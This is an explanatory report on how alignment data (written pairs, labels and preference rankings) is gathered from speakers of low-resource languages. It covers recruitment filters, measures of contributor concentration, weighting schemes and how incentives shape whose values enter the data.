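# Whose values enter alignment data supplied by low-resource language communities

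## What alignment data is and how a language community comes to supply it

Developers train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. A pretrained model can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave the right name, then continued with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia. A model that had also gone through the second stage, post-training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

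Alignment data, used in that second stage, consists of the examples, rankings and labels that teach a model how to respond. Anyone who writes, edits, ranks or labels it is a contributor. Developers can draw on thousands of contributors for English, but a few volunteers or hired speakers may supply nearly all the data for a language with little digital text. Those few people then shape the conversational style of a model that serves millions, and some of the opinions it expresses.

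*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment data" more narrowly, for data that makes models more helpful and less harmful, and treats ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs separately. The wider sense, which includes those pairs, is more useful for asking whose values enter the data, because a question about food can reflect a contributor's outlook as easily as a ranking can.

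### Written pairs and labels

The simplest alignment data is a prompt with a written response. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a pair that a Somali speaker wrote for Aya, a volunteer project covering 65 languages. In the prompt, the speaker asks what many Somalis eat every day and some find it difficult to have a meal without. In the response, the speaker answers bananas, adding that many Somalis love them and that the country is known for exporting them.

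Other speakers can edit or rate such a pair. Software then adds markers showing which text belongs to the user and which to the assistant. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same prediction exercise as pretraining, but on this new material. The model receives the question and predicts the contributor's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Where the model gave the contributor's actual next token a low probability, training adjusts the model to raise that probability. Developers leave the prompt out of the scoring, as Lambert explains, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions. The prompt still matters a good deal because it makes bananas the topic of the answer.

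A label is a smaller contribution, since a rater only reads an existing text and picks a category. For *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of tweets in African languages, native speakers marked each tweet as hateful, abusive/offensive, or neutral. Most tweets received three or four judgements and took the majority label. Developers can use such labels to train a classifier that screens a chatbot's output, or turn them into pairs of instructions and responses for training the chatbot itself. One template in the Aya collection presents a tweet with an instruction to classify its sentiment, and the response reads "I would classify the given tweet as:" followed by the label. Applying the template to thousands of tweets produces thousands of training pairs with no further writing, and the model learns to state the raters' judgement in the first person.

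### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt and a record of which one a rater preferred. For *IndoPref* (2025), fluent Indonesian speakers wrote 522 prompts and a language model generated responses. The researchers shuffled the responses and removed signs of their source, and raters then compared them in pairs. Some interfaces let a rater say how much better one response is, but developers commonly reduce this to a single winner before training. Preference pairs can also come from edits. *CAPO* (2025) treats a human correction of a machine translation as the preferred text and the uncorrected version as the rejected one.

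A few thousand such choices cannot cover everything a model might write, so developers use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten preferred A, the best-fitting lead for that pair is about 0.85.

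*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes r as the "latent true reward function representing human preferences". The formula uses one function for everybody and does not include the rater's identity. Suppose every older rater prefers a formal greeting and every younger rater a casual one. With equal numbers of each, the fitted difference in reward between the greetings is zero, the same as if no rater had a preference. With nine younger raters to one older, the casual greeting scores 2.2 points higher, and the reward model cannot represent the fact that the recruiter rather than the community set that ratio.

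In the older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point because the scores are reliable only for text similar to what the raters compared.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the language model's own probabilities play the part of the reward:

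reward = β × log(probability of the response now / its probability before this training)

Here β is a setting that controls how far the model may drift. Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a quantity that developers can optimise directly on the preference pairs. If training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the other, then with β at 0.1 the difference in reward is about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a rater would choose the preferred response. Because the rater did choose it, training continues to raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. The updates are strongest where the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

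Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the older method on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, using models of up to six billion parameters. But a model trained with DPO may not copy what raters liked, because training can make both the preferred and the rejected response less probable, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to text that appears nowhere in the data, which no rater would have judged.

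### What "low-resource" measures

A low-resource language has little digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. The standard scale comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). It sorts nearly 2,500 languages into classes from 0 to 5, based on the number of Wikipedia pages, as a proxy for plain text, and the number of labelled datasets in two large research catalogues. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) repeats the class counts, which appear below with examples.

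| Class | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labels | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Fijian |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Lao |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too few labels | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Bengali |
| 4 | Much text, fewer labels than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
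| 5 | Dominant online | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

*The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the amount of data in a language follows the history of who had technology and money, not the number of speakers. The languages in classes 0 to 2, which Joshi and colleagues treat as having limited data or none, have about 2.3 billion speakers, nearly as many as the seven languages in the top class. Joshi and colleagues open by comparing Dutch, with 29 million native speakers, and Somali, with 18 million. Dutch had about 2 million Wikipedia articles and Somali had 5,500. Bengali has far more speakers than Dutch but is a class below it, and *Structural Silence* (2026) still finds it badly served in technical areas such as code.

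Wikipedia is a rough proxy for how well resourced a language is. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for using the volume of text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, instead. More importantly for this report, neither measure counts alignment data specifically. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examined the main open datasets for DPO and found most of them 96–99% English. The exception was about 12% non-English, chiefly French and German. By that standard, Indonesian and almost every other language are low-resource too.

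### How the data arrives

Open volunteer projects accept contributions from anyone, which brings in languages that no company would pay for, but the work is spread unevenly. Arena is a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and *mR3* (2025) describes a release of roughly 140,000 of its votes in 126 languages. English accounts for 52%, and Polish, Russian and Chinese for another 22%. The remaining 122 languages average about 300 votes each. Volunteering also depends on conditions in the volunteers' countries. Peppin and colleagues recount that Aya's Burmese group began with 35 motivated volunteers and stopped contributing when civil war broke out, while power cuts in other countries ended planning calls early.

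A project can instead hire a local team. *AfriHate* recruited and trained native speakers, and put a native-speaking lead in charge of quality for each language. This gives the organisers control over who takes part, though they then depend on the lead's contacts.

Developers without such contacts can work through a partner organisation that has them, such as a university, a language association or a data company. In the commercial arrangement Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. A contract of around $500,000 counts as small. Vendors favour big budgets and famous customers, so they are unlikely to prioritise a project in Lao. Their standard terms also often forbid releasing the data openly.

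Researchers can also post tasks on commercial platforms, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, Prolific and Clickworker, where registered workers do them for a fee. These workers rarely deal directly with the researchers, and *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform* (2025) describes them as outsourced labour more than potential long-term collaborators. This is the easy option for English, but *AfriHate* found that annotators for African languages were so scarce on Mechanical Turk and Prolific that ordinary crowdsourcing was impractical.

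Even widely spoken languages can have too few workers on crowdsourcing platforms. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports too few Chinese participants on Prolific to balance a sample by education at scale, although Chinese has more native speakers than any other language. Ziems and colleagues note that the platforms have limited global coverage. People in many countries also have unreliable electricity and internet connections. The shortage is probably also partly self-sustaining. If nobody posts tasks in Fon, Fon speakers have no reason to register, and researchers who look for them find none and go elsewhere.

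Alignment data from elsewhere is often translated. *Relic* (2025) built preference test sets in low-resource Indian languages by machine-translating three English ones and having people check the wording. One of the three was PKU-SafeRLHF, for which Peking University hired 28 annotators, according to Ziems and colleagues. The checkers could correct a response's grammar, but the judgments of which response was better still came from the original raters.

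### Four things "values" can mean

The most obvious values in alignment data are moral judgements, such as whether a tweet is hateful or whether a model should help with a dubious request. The data also carries social norms, which are conventions about what is proper, such as how to address an elder or how directly to refuse an invitation. People can follow these norms carefully without thinking it wicked to break them. A third kind of value is taste in style, which covers length, warmth and layout. A fourth is beliefs about what is worth asking, which show up in the prompts before anyone has judged anything. The Somali banana question contains no moral claim, but it reflects a view that daily life in Somalia is a fit subject for a chatbot.

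Each kind of data records some of these more than others. Labels such as "hateful" record mostly moral judgements and norms, and written prompts record what seemed worth asking. Preference pairs are harder to interpret. Lambert holds that training on preferences is largely about style, and illustrates this with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one brisk and one sympathetic. A rater may pick the sympathetic reply because they like its tone or because they believe one owes kindness to a frightened person, and the dataset records the same choice in both cases.

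The click may not even express the rater's own view. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that deciding which preferences to encode means, in practice, deciding whose preferences to encode. It distinguishes descriptive collection, in which raters apply their own understanding of a word like "harmful", from prescriptive collection, in which they follow a detailed definition. Under a prescriptive scheme, a Hausa speaker may supply fluent Hausa while applying somebody else's idea of harm. Ziems and colleagues observe that the client or project manager often chooses which values take priority.

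Even a sincere personal judgement is evidence about only one person. A contributor can believe "I find this rude" without believing "most people here would find this rude", or the reverse. People who share a language also don't necessarily form a single community. Singh and colleagues warn that French data might include plenty about the food and songs of France but little about Québec, Togo or Senegal. Lambert's list of open questions includes how many contributors it takes to represent a population.

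## Recruiting contributors and measuring who did the work

Language projects don't draw their contributors at random. Some speakers never hear about the project, others can't take part, and many sign up and then do nothing. The people who write or label the data can therefore be quite different from the community they represent, and readers usually can't tell this from the headcount a project advertises.

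### How the pool narrows

Some of the best evidence on who joins comes from speech projects, which recruit thousands of people and note their age, gender and schooling. These projects look for contributors in the same places as alignment projects and run into the same obstacles. However, their recordings don't show contributors' values, because people can read a sentence aloud or describe a photograph without judging which answer is better or what is offensive.

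Internet access is the most obvious obstacle. For *AfriVoices-KE*, Wanzare, Amol and colleagues (2026) paid 4,677 people to record about 3,000 hours of speech in five Kenyan languages through a mobile app. The app ran unreliably on older budget phones and used a lot of data, and weak rural networks delayed uploads. Anyone whose phone failed at registration left before the organisers could note who they were.

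Text-based projects also need people who can read and write. Singh and colleagues asked Aya's volunteers to work in languages they could comfortably write, and concede that this approach cannot serve languages without a written tradition. For *VAANI*, Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded 158,441 people across 165 Indian districts saying whatever came to mind as they looked at images, so people who couldn't read could take part. An alignment project could also collect questions by voice, though a literate transcriber would then have some influence over the wording.

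Free time matters even when the work is paid. Among the AfriVoices-KE contributors, 27.8% were unemployed and 25.7% were students, while only 8.8% were employees. Aya's contributors were unpaid, and Singh and colleagues attribute their motives to community, identity and social justice. Relying on such volunteers selects for people with particular values. Someone who spends unpaid evenings getting their language into a chatbot probably cares more about its survival than their neighbours do, whatever their age or gender.

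English matters most for the go-betweens. AfriVoices-KE hired field staff who spoke English and Swahili as well as the local language, and who helped write the prompts. English was also common among Aya's volunteers. The organisers asked people to focus on other languages, but 130 contributed in English anyway, 95 of them as second-language speakers. A person who speaks only Maasai can take part in a project like AfriVoices-KE only if a go-between finds them.

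Projects usually recruit contributors through somebody's contacts. Wanzare and colleagues relied on local mobilisers, often respected community figures, partly because many people distrusted the project. These people didn't want to hand over ID and phone numbers and doubted they would be paid. A recruiter whom people already know can solve this, but will mainly reach people within their own circle. Identity checks also narrow the pool. VAANI's vendors used official documents to verify that each speaker was native to the postcode on record, which presumably excluded people without papers and people who had moved.

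Together, the filters produce a well-educated pool. In AfriVoices-KE, 64.0% of contributors had tertiary education and 2.6% had only been to primary school. Someone with a recent phone, fluent reading, good English and a friend on the project is quite likely to be a graduate. Because the filters overlap so much, they probably exclude fewer people in total than six unrelated filters would, but they keep excluding the same people.

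### Records that would reveal it

A project can detect these filters only if it writes down the right things about each contributor.

| Filter | What to record |
|---|---|
| Internet access | Phone model, failed registrations and uploads, place of residence |
| Literacy | Whether the person read the prompt, heard it or saw a picture |
| Free time | Employment status, hours contributed |
| English | Every language the person speaks, and the one they use at home |
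| Personal networks | Who recruited them |
| Education | Highest qualification |

Pulikodan and colleagues collected much of this, including the brand of phone and the number of years a speaker had lived in each place. The demographics file that Singh and colleagues released with Aya gives age range, gender, country, languages and dialects. It doesn't cover schooling or work, so readers can't use it to work out how many volunteers were graduates. Any of these figures also needs to be compared with the figure for all speakers of the language, and a national census may not break schooling down by language.

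People also skip the questions. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports no gender label on 41.97% of the recordings in the Pashto part of Common Voice, a Mozilla project for which volunteers record sentences. In AfriVoices-KE, 39.5% of contributors have no recorded age, largely because of gaps in the files for scripted sessions.

### Registered users and active contributors

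Singh and colleagues report demographics for Aya's 2,997 registered users, of whom 68.1% identified as male and about 28% as female. More than two-thirds were aged 18 to 35 (the brackets in their chart add up to 78.5%), and about 2% were over 55.

Registered users did not have to contribute, and the demographics file lists 1,456 annotators, fewer than half the number who registered. This is consistent with the paper's average of 24.75 annotators for each of 65 languages, which adds up to about 1,600, because that total counts people who worked in two or more languages more than once. Singh and colleagues report gender only for registered users, so the 68.1% figure for men could be too high or too low for the people who did the work, and even further from the share of the data that men wrote. Anyone can check, because every example has an anonymous contributor ID that also appears in the demographics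 file.

The work on Aya was very unevenly spread. The median language had 15 annotators. In 12 languages the five most active people supplied everything, and Zulu and Sindhi each had a single person who did all the writing and editing. Aya relied on volunteers to review one another's work within each language, so the one Sindhi contributor had no reviewer. The project set no individual quotas, although it had a leaderboard.

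Work in a low-resource language can be spread evenly among contributors. Malagasy had one of the most even distributions in Aya, along with Tamil, Nepali, Hindi, English and Portuguese. It also received the most examples of any language, 14,597, while Kurdish received the fewest, 79.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that the German non-profit LAION began in 2022, seems to have drawn an even narrower group. Ziems and colleagues report that over 13,000 volunteers contributed in 35 languages, and that 89.1% identified as male, with a median age of 26. They don't say how many of the 13,000 answered the demographic questions. Half the data is in English and another fifth in German, so the overall figures mostly describe people who wrote in those languages. The few contributors in a smaller language could be very different.

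### The effective number of contributors

A headcount treats a person who wrote two examples the same as a person who wrote two thousand. The effective number of contributors corrects for this. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the contributors' shares of the data, then

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

When ten people supply 10% each, the squares of their shares add up to 0.1, and the effective number of contributors is 1/0.1, or 10. If one person supplies 55% and nine others supply 5% each, the squares are 0.3025 for the largest contributor and 0.0025 for each of the others. They add up to 0.325, so the effective number is 1/0.325, or about 3.1. The sum is also the chance that two examples picked at random come from the same person. Here that chance is 32.5%, roughly what three equal contributors would produce.

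Recruiting more casual helpers barely raises the effective number of contributors. If ninety people instead of nine shared the remaining 45%, the headcount would rise from 10 to 91, but the effective number would rise only from 3.1 to 3.3. Reducing the busiest person's share helps far more. If that person supplied 19% and the nine others 9% each, the effective number would be 9.2.

The same example shows how a balanced pool of contributors can produce unbalanced data. If the busiest person is a man and five of the other nine are women, then women make up half the contributors but wrote only a quarter of the data.

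The effective number of contributors can't exceed the headcount, so it is 15 or lower for at least half of Aya's languages, 5 or lower for twelve, and 1 for Zulu and Sindhi. A few lines of code could compute the exact numbers from the contributor IDs, but each ID identifies whoever submitted a pair, presumably the editor if the pair was edited. About a fifth of Aya's pairs (43,641 of 204,114) are edited versions of pairs that Aya volunteers had already written. A count based on IDs alone would miss that the first writers chose the topics of these pairs.

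Jahani and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for Pashto. The coefficient is 0 when everybody contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person in a large group does everything. It would be 0.94 if 6% of the speakers had split the work equally and the rest had done nothing. The Gini coefficient doesn't determine the effective number of contributors, but it does set an upper limit. With 6,654 speakers and a Gini of 0.941, the effective number can be at most about 440, which would be high for most text projects in small languages.

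### Small panels

Labelling projects often do the opposite and choose a few people carefully. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of online abuse against women in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili, which by their estimate together have nearly 500 million speakers. They describe nine annotators: three for Arabic, four for Swahili (one replaced another partway through) and two for French. All nine were women with degrees, and the Arabic and Swahili annotators were between 25 and 35. Most came through partner organisations, as members or consultants. They chose women because women are the main targets of this abuse, but acknowledge that this leaves out other targets, such as gay men.

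Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *GENDIS*, also used nine annotators, recruited through professional networks. Three each from India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments from their own country, first for whether a comment referred to gender and then for whether it did so positively, negatively or neutrally. Each team had two women and one man. The Indians were all students in their twenties. The Kenyans were in their twenties and thirties, with degrees in fields such as engineering and law. The Nigerians were in their thirties and forties and came from computing, business and medicine.

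Every annotator labelled every comment from their country, so the effective number of annotators is three per country, the highest that three people can reach. The measure doesn't account for how alike the annotators are, so three graduates from one professional circle score the same as a farmer, a nurse and a retired teacher.

Panels this small can also miss whole languages. The Nigerian annotators reported speaking English, Hausa and Yoruba, but Igbo appears in about 7% of the Nigerian comments. The Indian team reported English, Hindi and Bengali and some familiarity with other languages, and Tamil appears in 11% of the Indian comments. The guidelines told annotators to use a translation tool for language they couldn't confidently understand, so the "local" judgement of some Igbo comments may have been a Yoruba or Hausa speaker's reading of a machine translation.

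Publishing details about so few people raises a privacy problem. Koch and colleagues describe their annotators only by country team, because individual profiles could identify them. A project with a large pool can safely publish a detailed breakdown, and no single contributor matters much. If only one person contributed the Sindhi data, outsiders have more reason to want to know who it was, and an age range, a gender and a country may be enough to identify that person.

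### From skewed demographics to skewed values

Ziems and colleagues say that demographic biases like OpenAssistant's "will skew the values, perspectives, and interests" in the data. They may well be right, but they don't test the claim, and it doesn't follow automatically. The young men who volunteer have to differ from other speakers on the question at hand, and the difference has to affect their answers to the task. One of Aya's Irish prompts asks for information about Dublin. A grandmother and a student would presumably name the same river in their answers, but their advice on how to speak to a priest might be very different. Raters' own views have less influence when they apply somebody else's definitions, as they did for both ALTO and GENDIS.

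There is some evidence that identity affects judgements of abuse. Zhang and colleagues recruited only women for ALTO, partly because earlier research had found that people in the group a post attacks often judge it differently from the majority. ALTO can't add to that evidence because it had no men for comparison. GENDIS had one man and two women per country. If the man disagrees with the women, the reason may be his gender, his engineering background or his personal views, and Koch and colleagues accept that their panels are too small to tell.

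Their results do give one reason not to read too much into gender. They measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.83 in India and 0.49 in Nigeria on whether comments treated gender positively, negatively or neutrally. The teams had the same mix of men and women, so the mix can't explain the gap. It might instead be due to differences in the comments, the annotators' languages, or the six particular people involved.

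Contributors' personal interests can shape data in ways that demographic tables would not predict. Aya's Telugu organiser told a Toronto newspaper that the team had included as many Sathakams, a traditional form of poetry, as they could find. Sathakams are part of the school curriculum, so this may well have suited other Telugu speakers, but somebody with different interests might have collected questions about cricket. The tables can also make the group of contributors look narrower than it was. Several Aya volunteers contributed with their grandparents, whose words would then appear under the volunteer's age.

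A project could test this directly at fairly low cost. It could give 200 items that its contributors have already judged to 30 people from a group the pool lacks, then check whether the two groups differ by more than people within each group do. Without such a test, a demographic skew is a good reason to suspect that the values are skewed too, but it doesn't show in which direction or by how much.

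The share of examples each contributor wrote is stronger evidence of whose values enter the data than contributors' demographics. When one person wrote all the Zulu examples, any outlook in them came through that person, which is clear without knowing their age or gender. The examples can't show how many other Zulu speakers share that outlook.

### Quotas, caps and weights

AfriVoices-KE aimed for equal numbers of men and women and at least 15% of contributors in each of five age bands, but it missed the age target. Three of the bands covered people aged 40 and over, so that group should have made up at least 45% of contributors. The recorded share over 40 was 5.2%, and it would have reached only 44.7% even if every contributor of unknown age had been over 40. Women made up 40.6% of contributors overall, with gender missing for 11.1%, but the balance varied by language: the Kikuyu group was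 54.4% women, while the Somali group was 60.0% men. A project could meet an overall gender quota despite such imbalances, so each language needs its own quota.

Recruiters can also meet a quota with whoever is easiest to reach. Wanzare and colleagues recorded education but describe no quota for it, and most contributors were college-educated. A project could add education to its quotas, but every added trait multiplies the number of combinations to fill. Two genders, five age bands and three levels of schooling make 30 combinations, twice the median number of annotators per language in Aya.

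Capping each person's contribution limits concentration. If nobody supplies more than a fraction c of the data, the effective number of contributors is at least 1/c, so a 10% cap guarantees at least ten. VAANI limited each speaker to 15 minutes and collected about 200 hours in most districts, which takes about 800 speakers, the minimum that Pulikodan and colleagues required per district. VAANI could recruit that many because its vendors had coordinators travelling around every district to find people. In Aya, a cap would have left Zulu with less data and still only one contributor.

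Trimming the data afterwards has a similar drawback. In the example of one person with 55% and nine with 5% each, cutting the busiest person back to 5% of the original total would raise the effective number to ten but discard half the dataset. Reweighting keeps every example and changes how much each one counts in training. The weight is the share a person or group should have divided by the share it has. To give all ten people equal influence, each of the busiest person's examples would count 0.18 times and everyone else's twice.

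The same method can correct for demographic imbalance. Suppose women are half of a language's speakers but only two of ten equally active raters. Each woman's judgements get a weight of 50/20, or 2.5, and each man's get 50/80, or 0.625. Women now have half the influence, matching their share of speakers, but each of the two women has a quarter of the total. With these new shares, the formula gives an effective number of 6.4, down from 10, because the data now depends more on two people.

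Those two women also have to represent all the other women. If both are graduates from the capital, the weighting gives half the influence to female graduates from the capital, and village women are still absent. Weighting also requires knowing which group each contributor belongs to, and the Pashto project couldn't identify the speaker's gender for two in five recordings.

Very small groups need very large weights. In the Pashto data, 79.16% of the recordings come from people in their twenties and thirties and less than 0.1% from people aged 60 and over. To raise the older group to even 5% of the total, each of its recordings would have to count at least fifty times. If these were preference judgements, one mistaken choice by an older contributor would outweigh dozens of careful choices by younger people.

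Weighting cannot correct for a group with no members in the pool, because there are no judgements to weight. If nobody over sixty contributed, a project can assume that they would have answered like people in their fifties and give those people extra weight, but then the data contains the project's guess about older speakers. The project can get older speakers' actual judgements only by asking them.

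## Paying, crediting and giving contributors control

People are more likely to take part in a project if they get something out of it, such as money, recognition or a say over how others use the data. What a project offers affects the data by changing who takes part and what they produce. An hourly wage might bring in a market trader who couldn't afford to volunteer. It might also make a student who would have volunteered anyway work more carefully.

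These effects are hard to tell apart, even in an experiment. In *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, Lyons and Zhang (2019) ran one on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers classify images for scientists. They invited 3,300 randomly chosen users to answer six questions about photos of Kenyan rangeland, such as whether they showed trees or animals. A third of the users got a plain invitation. Another third also read that their work would advance crowd science and machine learning, and the rest read that it would save the researchers from hiring student assistants.

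Only 197 people took part. Those who received the plain invitation got every question right on 35% of images, compared with 49% for those who read about advancing science and 45% for the student-assistant group. The student-assistant group's improvement could easily be chance (p = 0.155). The science and student-assistant groups both classified fewer images than the plain-invitation group.

Lyons and Zhang say they cannot tell whether the extra sentence attracted more careful people or made the same people more careful. In an optional survey, people who received the plain invitation reported spending 7–10 hours a month on Zooniverse, compared with 3–6 hours for the student-assistant group. This suggests the invitations may have attracted somewhat different people, though fewer than 35 people per group answered. A language project faces the same uncertainty, since "Help save our language"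 and "help train AI" might attract different speakers to identical work.

The table lists the likely effects of the main incentives. These are based more on how each incentive works than on experiments. Most projects combine several incentives.

| Incentive | Who it may attract | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteering for the cause | People with free time who care about the language | Whatever contributors enjoy doing |
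| Points and leaderboards | Competitive people | Volume |
| Pay per item | People who need money and work fast | Speed |
| Hourly pay | People who need money, including slow workers | Time spent |
| Bonus for accuracy | People who expect to pass the checks | Matching the organiser's answer |
| Bonus for agreement | People who expect to fit in | Predicting other raters |
| Authorship | Researchers and students | Reaching the threshold for authorship |
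| Shared ownership | People who distrust outsiders | Data the community can use later |

### Aya's points and gifts

Aya rewarded its volunteers but did not pay them. Editing both the prompt and the response of a pair earned three leaderboard points, according to Aya's *Language Ambassador Guide*, written for the volunteers who organised the work in each language. The guide encouraged these organisers to praise recent contributors by name and challenge them to reach the next milestone. Singh and colleagues report that people who made 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing, and that a bot in the project's chat server announced the ten top scorers every day.

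Singh and colleagues found no carrier that would deliver the gifts to Somalia or Yemen, and sending a T-shirt to Palestine would have cost about $294.

The leaderboard also ranked people by an "Aya score", which took account of other volunteers' ratings:

score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ / T) × C

E is the number of pairs a person edited, and C is the number they wrote from scratch. Q is the average rating, from 1 to 5, that reviewers gave the person's edits. T₊/T is the fraction of the person's reviewed original pairs that got a positive response. A rating of 3 meant no noticeable difference from the unedited version, so someone whose edits averaged 3 or less earned nothing for them. At an average of 5, each edit was worth two points, twice as much as an original pair that everyone liked.

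Singh and colleagues intended the score to encourage quality, but it also grows with volume. Someone who wrote 100 pairs with 95% approval would score 95, while someone who wrote 1,000 pairs with 50% approval would score 500. This could lead to fewer people writing most of the data. Aya's released data averages about 3,140 pairs per language, so a volunteer aiming for the 5,000 landmark could easily supply most of a language's data. Very active volunteers might have contributed as much without a leaderboard, though, and there was no comparison group to test this.

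### Why edited answers grew longer

Aya's editors made responses 25% longer on average, and 40% longer when another Aya volunteer had written the original. Singh and colleagues also found a fairly weak correlation (0.27) between the combined length of a prompt and response and the pair's approval rate. Length accounts for about 7% of the variation in approval.

The guidelines are a simpler explanation for the longer text than the points, since an edit to a prompt and response earned three points whether it added one sentence or ten. The guidelines called for more detail and context because many existing responses were only a word or so long. They also defined a good pair as one with full sentences and a reasonable length, so volunteers who approved longer pairs may also have been following instructions.

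The Aya score might still have contributed, since an edit counted only if it looked better than the original, and a longer answer looks like more work. Testing this would have required some volunteers to edit without the instruction and others to edit without the points. The 25% figure is also somewhat inflated because the organisers released only edits that changed at least five characters, which excludes many edits that barely affected length.

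Answer length is a matter of stylistic taste, one of the four kinds of values in alignment data. Singh and colleagues expect models trained on Aya to give longer answers. If such a model gives long answers in Somali, part of the reason may be a guideline for all 65 languages, not a preference among Somali speakers. Longer answers also leave more room for a contributor's outlook, since a paragraph about who eats bananas and why is easier to slant than the one-word answer "bananas".

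### Paying by the item, the hour or the right answer

For *CRACKS* (2024), a dataset of geological faults labelled on Mechanical Turk, the researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour. They tried the task themselves and settled on $0.12 per image plus bonuses. Labelling all 400 images took them four to five hours, and workers who completed the full set earned between $71.20 and $91.20.

Paying per item penalises slow work. At $0.12 an item, a rater who takes 30 seconds earns $14.40 an hour and one who takes a minute earns $7.20. In a hate speech project, the slower rater might be stopping to consider whether an insult is a joke between friends. Hourly pay removes this penalty, but the organisers then need another way to check that people are working.

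The level of pay also affects who stays. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and found that the lowest rate they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. Nearly two-thirds based this on what they could earn elsewhere, so a project that pays less will tend to lose people with better options. Of the workers surveyed, 73.0% said bonuses would make them try harder, and 49.3% said higher pay would. One worker warned that very high pay makes people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before others take them.

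Experiments show that paying workers more can improve their work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) reports a test in which 800 workers played spot-the-difference under four randomly assigned pay schemes. Higher base pay and a bonus each led to more correct answers than low base pay. Similar numbers of people finished under every scheme, so the improvement probably came from workers trying harder rather than from differences in who finished.

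A bonus for accuracy requires somebody to decide what counts as accurate. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to label whether the building entrances in 100 photos were barrier-free for wheelchair users. They randomly assigned people to clear rules, incomplete rules or a vague standard, and offered about half of them £3 on top of a £4.50 base payment if they got at least eight out of ten randomly chosen images right.

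People with the bonus spent 27% longer on each image and were slightly more accurate, at 80.1% compared with 78.2%. Within the three instruction groups, the improvement was statistically significant only for people with clear rules. The rules made a much bigger difference than the bonus, with accuracy at 85.6% under clear rules and 74.9% under the vague standard.

However, one of the researchers had decided the correct labels in advance using the clear rules, which required ramps to have handrails. The vague standard said only that wheelchair users must be able to get in without help, so someone following it could reasonably accept a ramp without a handrail and be marked wrong. The measured "accuracy" therefore partly reflected agreement with a definition that some participants had never seen.

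This matters little when the subject is doorsteps, but a project that offered the same bonus for labelling hate speech correctly would be paying raters to apply the organiser's idea of hate speech.

### Paying raters to agree

When there is no known right answer, a project might pay raters for agreeing with one another. Suppose a rater finds a joke about widows offensive but expects 80% of the other raters to find it harmless. If the project pays ten cents for matching another rater chosen at random, the rater can expect to earn an average of two cents by answering honestly and eight by calling the joke harmless. If the bonus instead depends on matching the majority of nine other raters, the rater can expect to win it only about 2% of the time by answering honestly.

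If every rater in the minority gives in, the data will show unanimous agreement where one person in five objected. Keeping individual judgements won't recover the objections because nobody recorded them. The project's agreement statistics will also improve, which a developer may take as a sign of good data. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, points out that low agreement can come from unclear instructions or insufficient training, but also from a subjective task.

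Raters will change their answers to match the majority only if they know they are in the minority and care about the bonus. Someone who assumes that everybody shares their view will answer honestly, and someone with strong convictions may be willing to forgo six cents. But people from small or marginalised groups can probably tell when others disagree with them, and they may also need the money more.

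Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016), in *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, tested how the wording of a bonus affects judgements. They paid 1,135 people $0.50 each to label the main emotion in ten tweets and told them they might earn another $0.10. Each group was told the bonus was for something different, such as extra effort, satisfying experts or professors, or some kind of agreement with other workers. The wording made no significant difference on easy tweets. On difficult ones, such as sarcastic tweets, agreement was highest when the bonus was for answers that both agreed with others' and were novel, and lowest when it was for effort.

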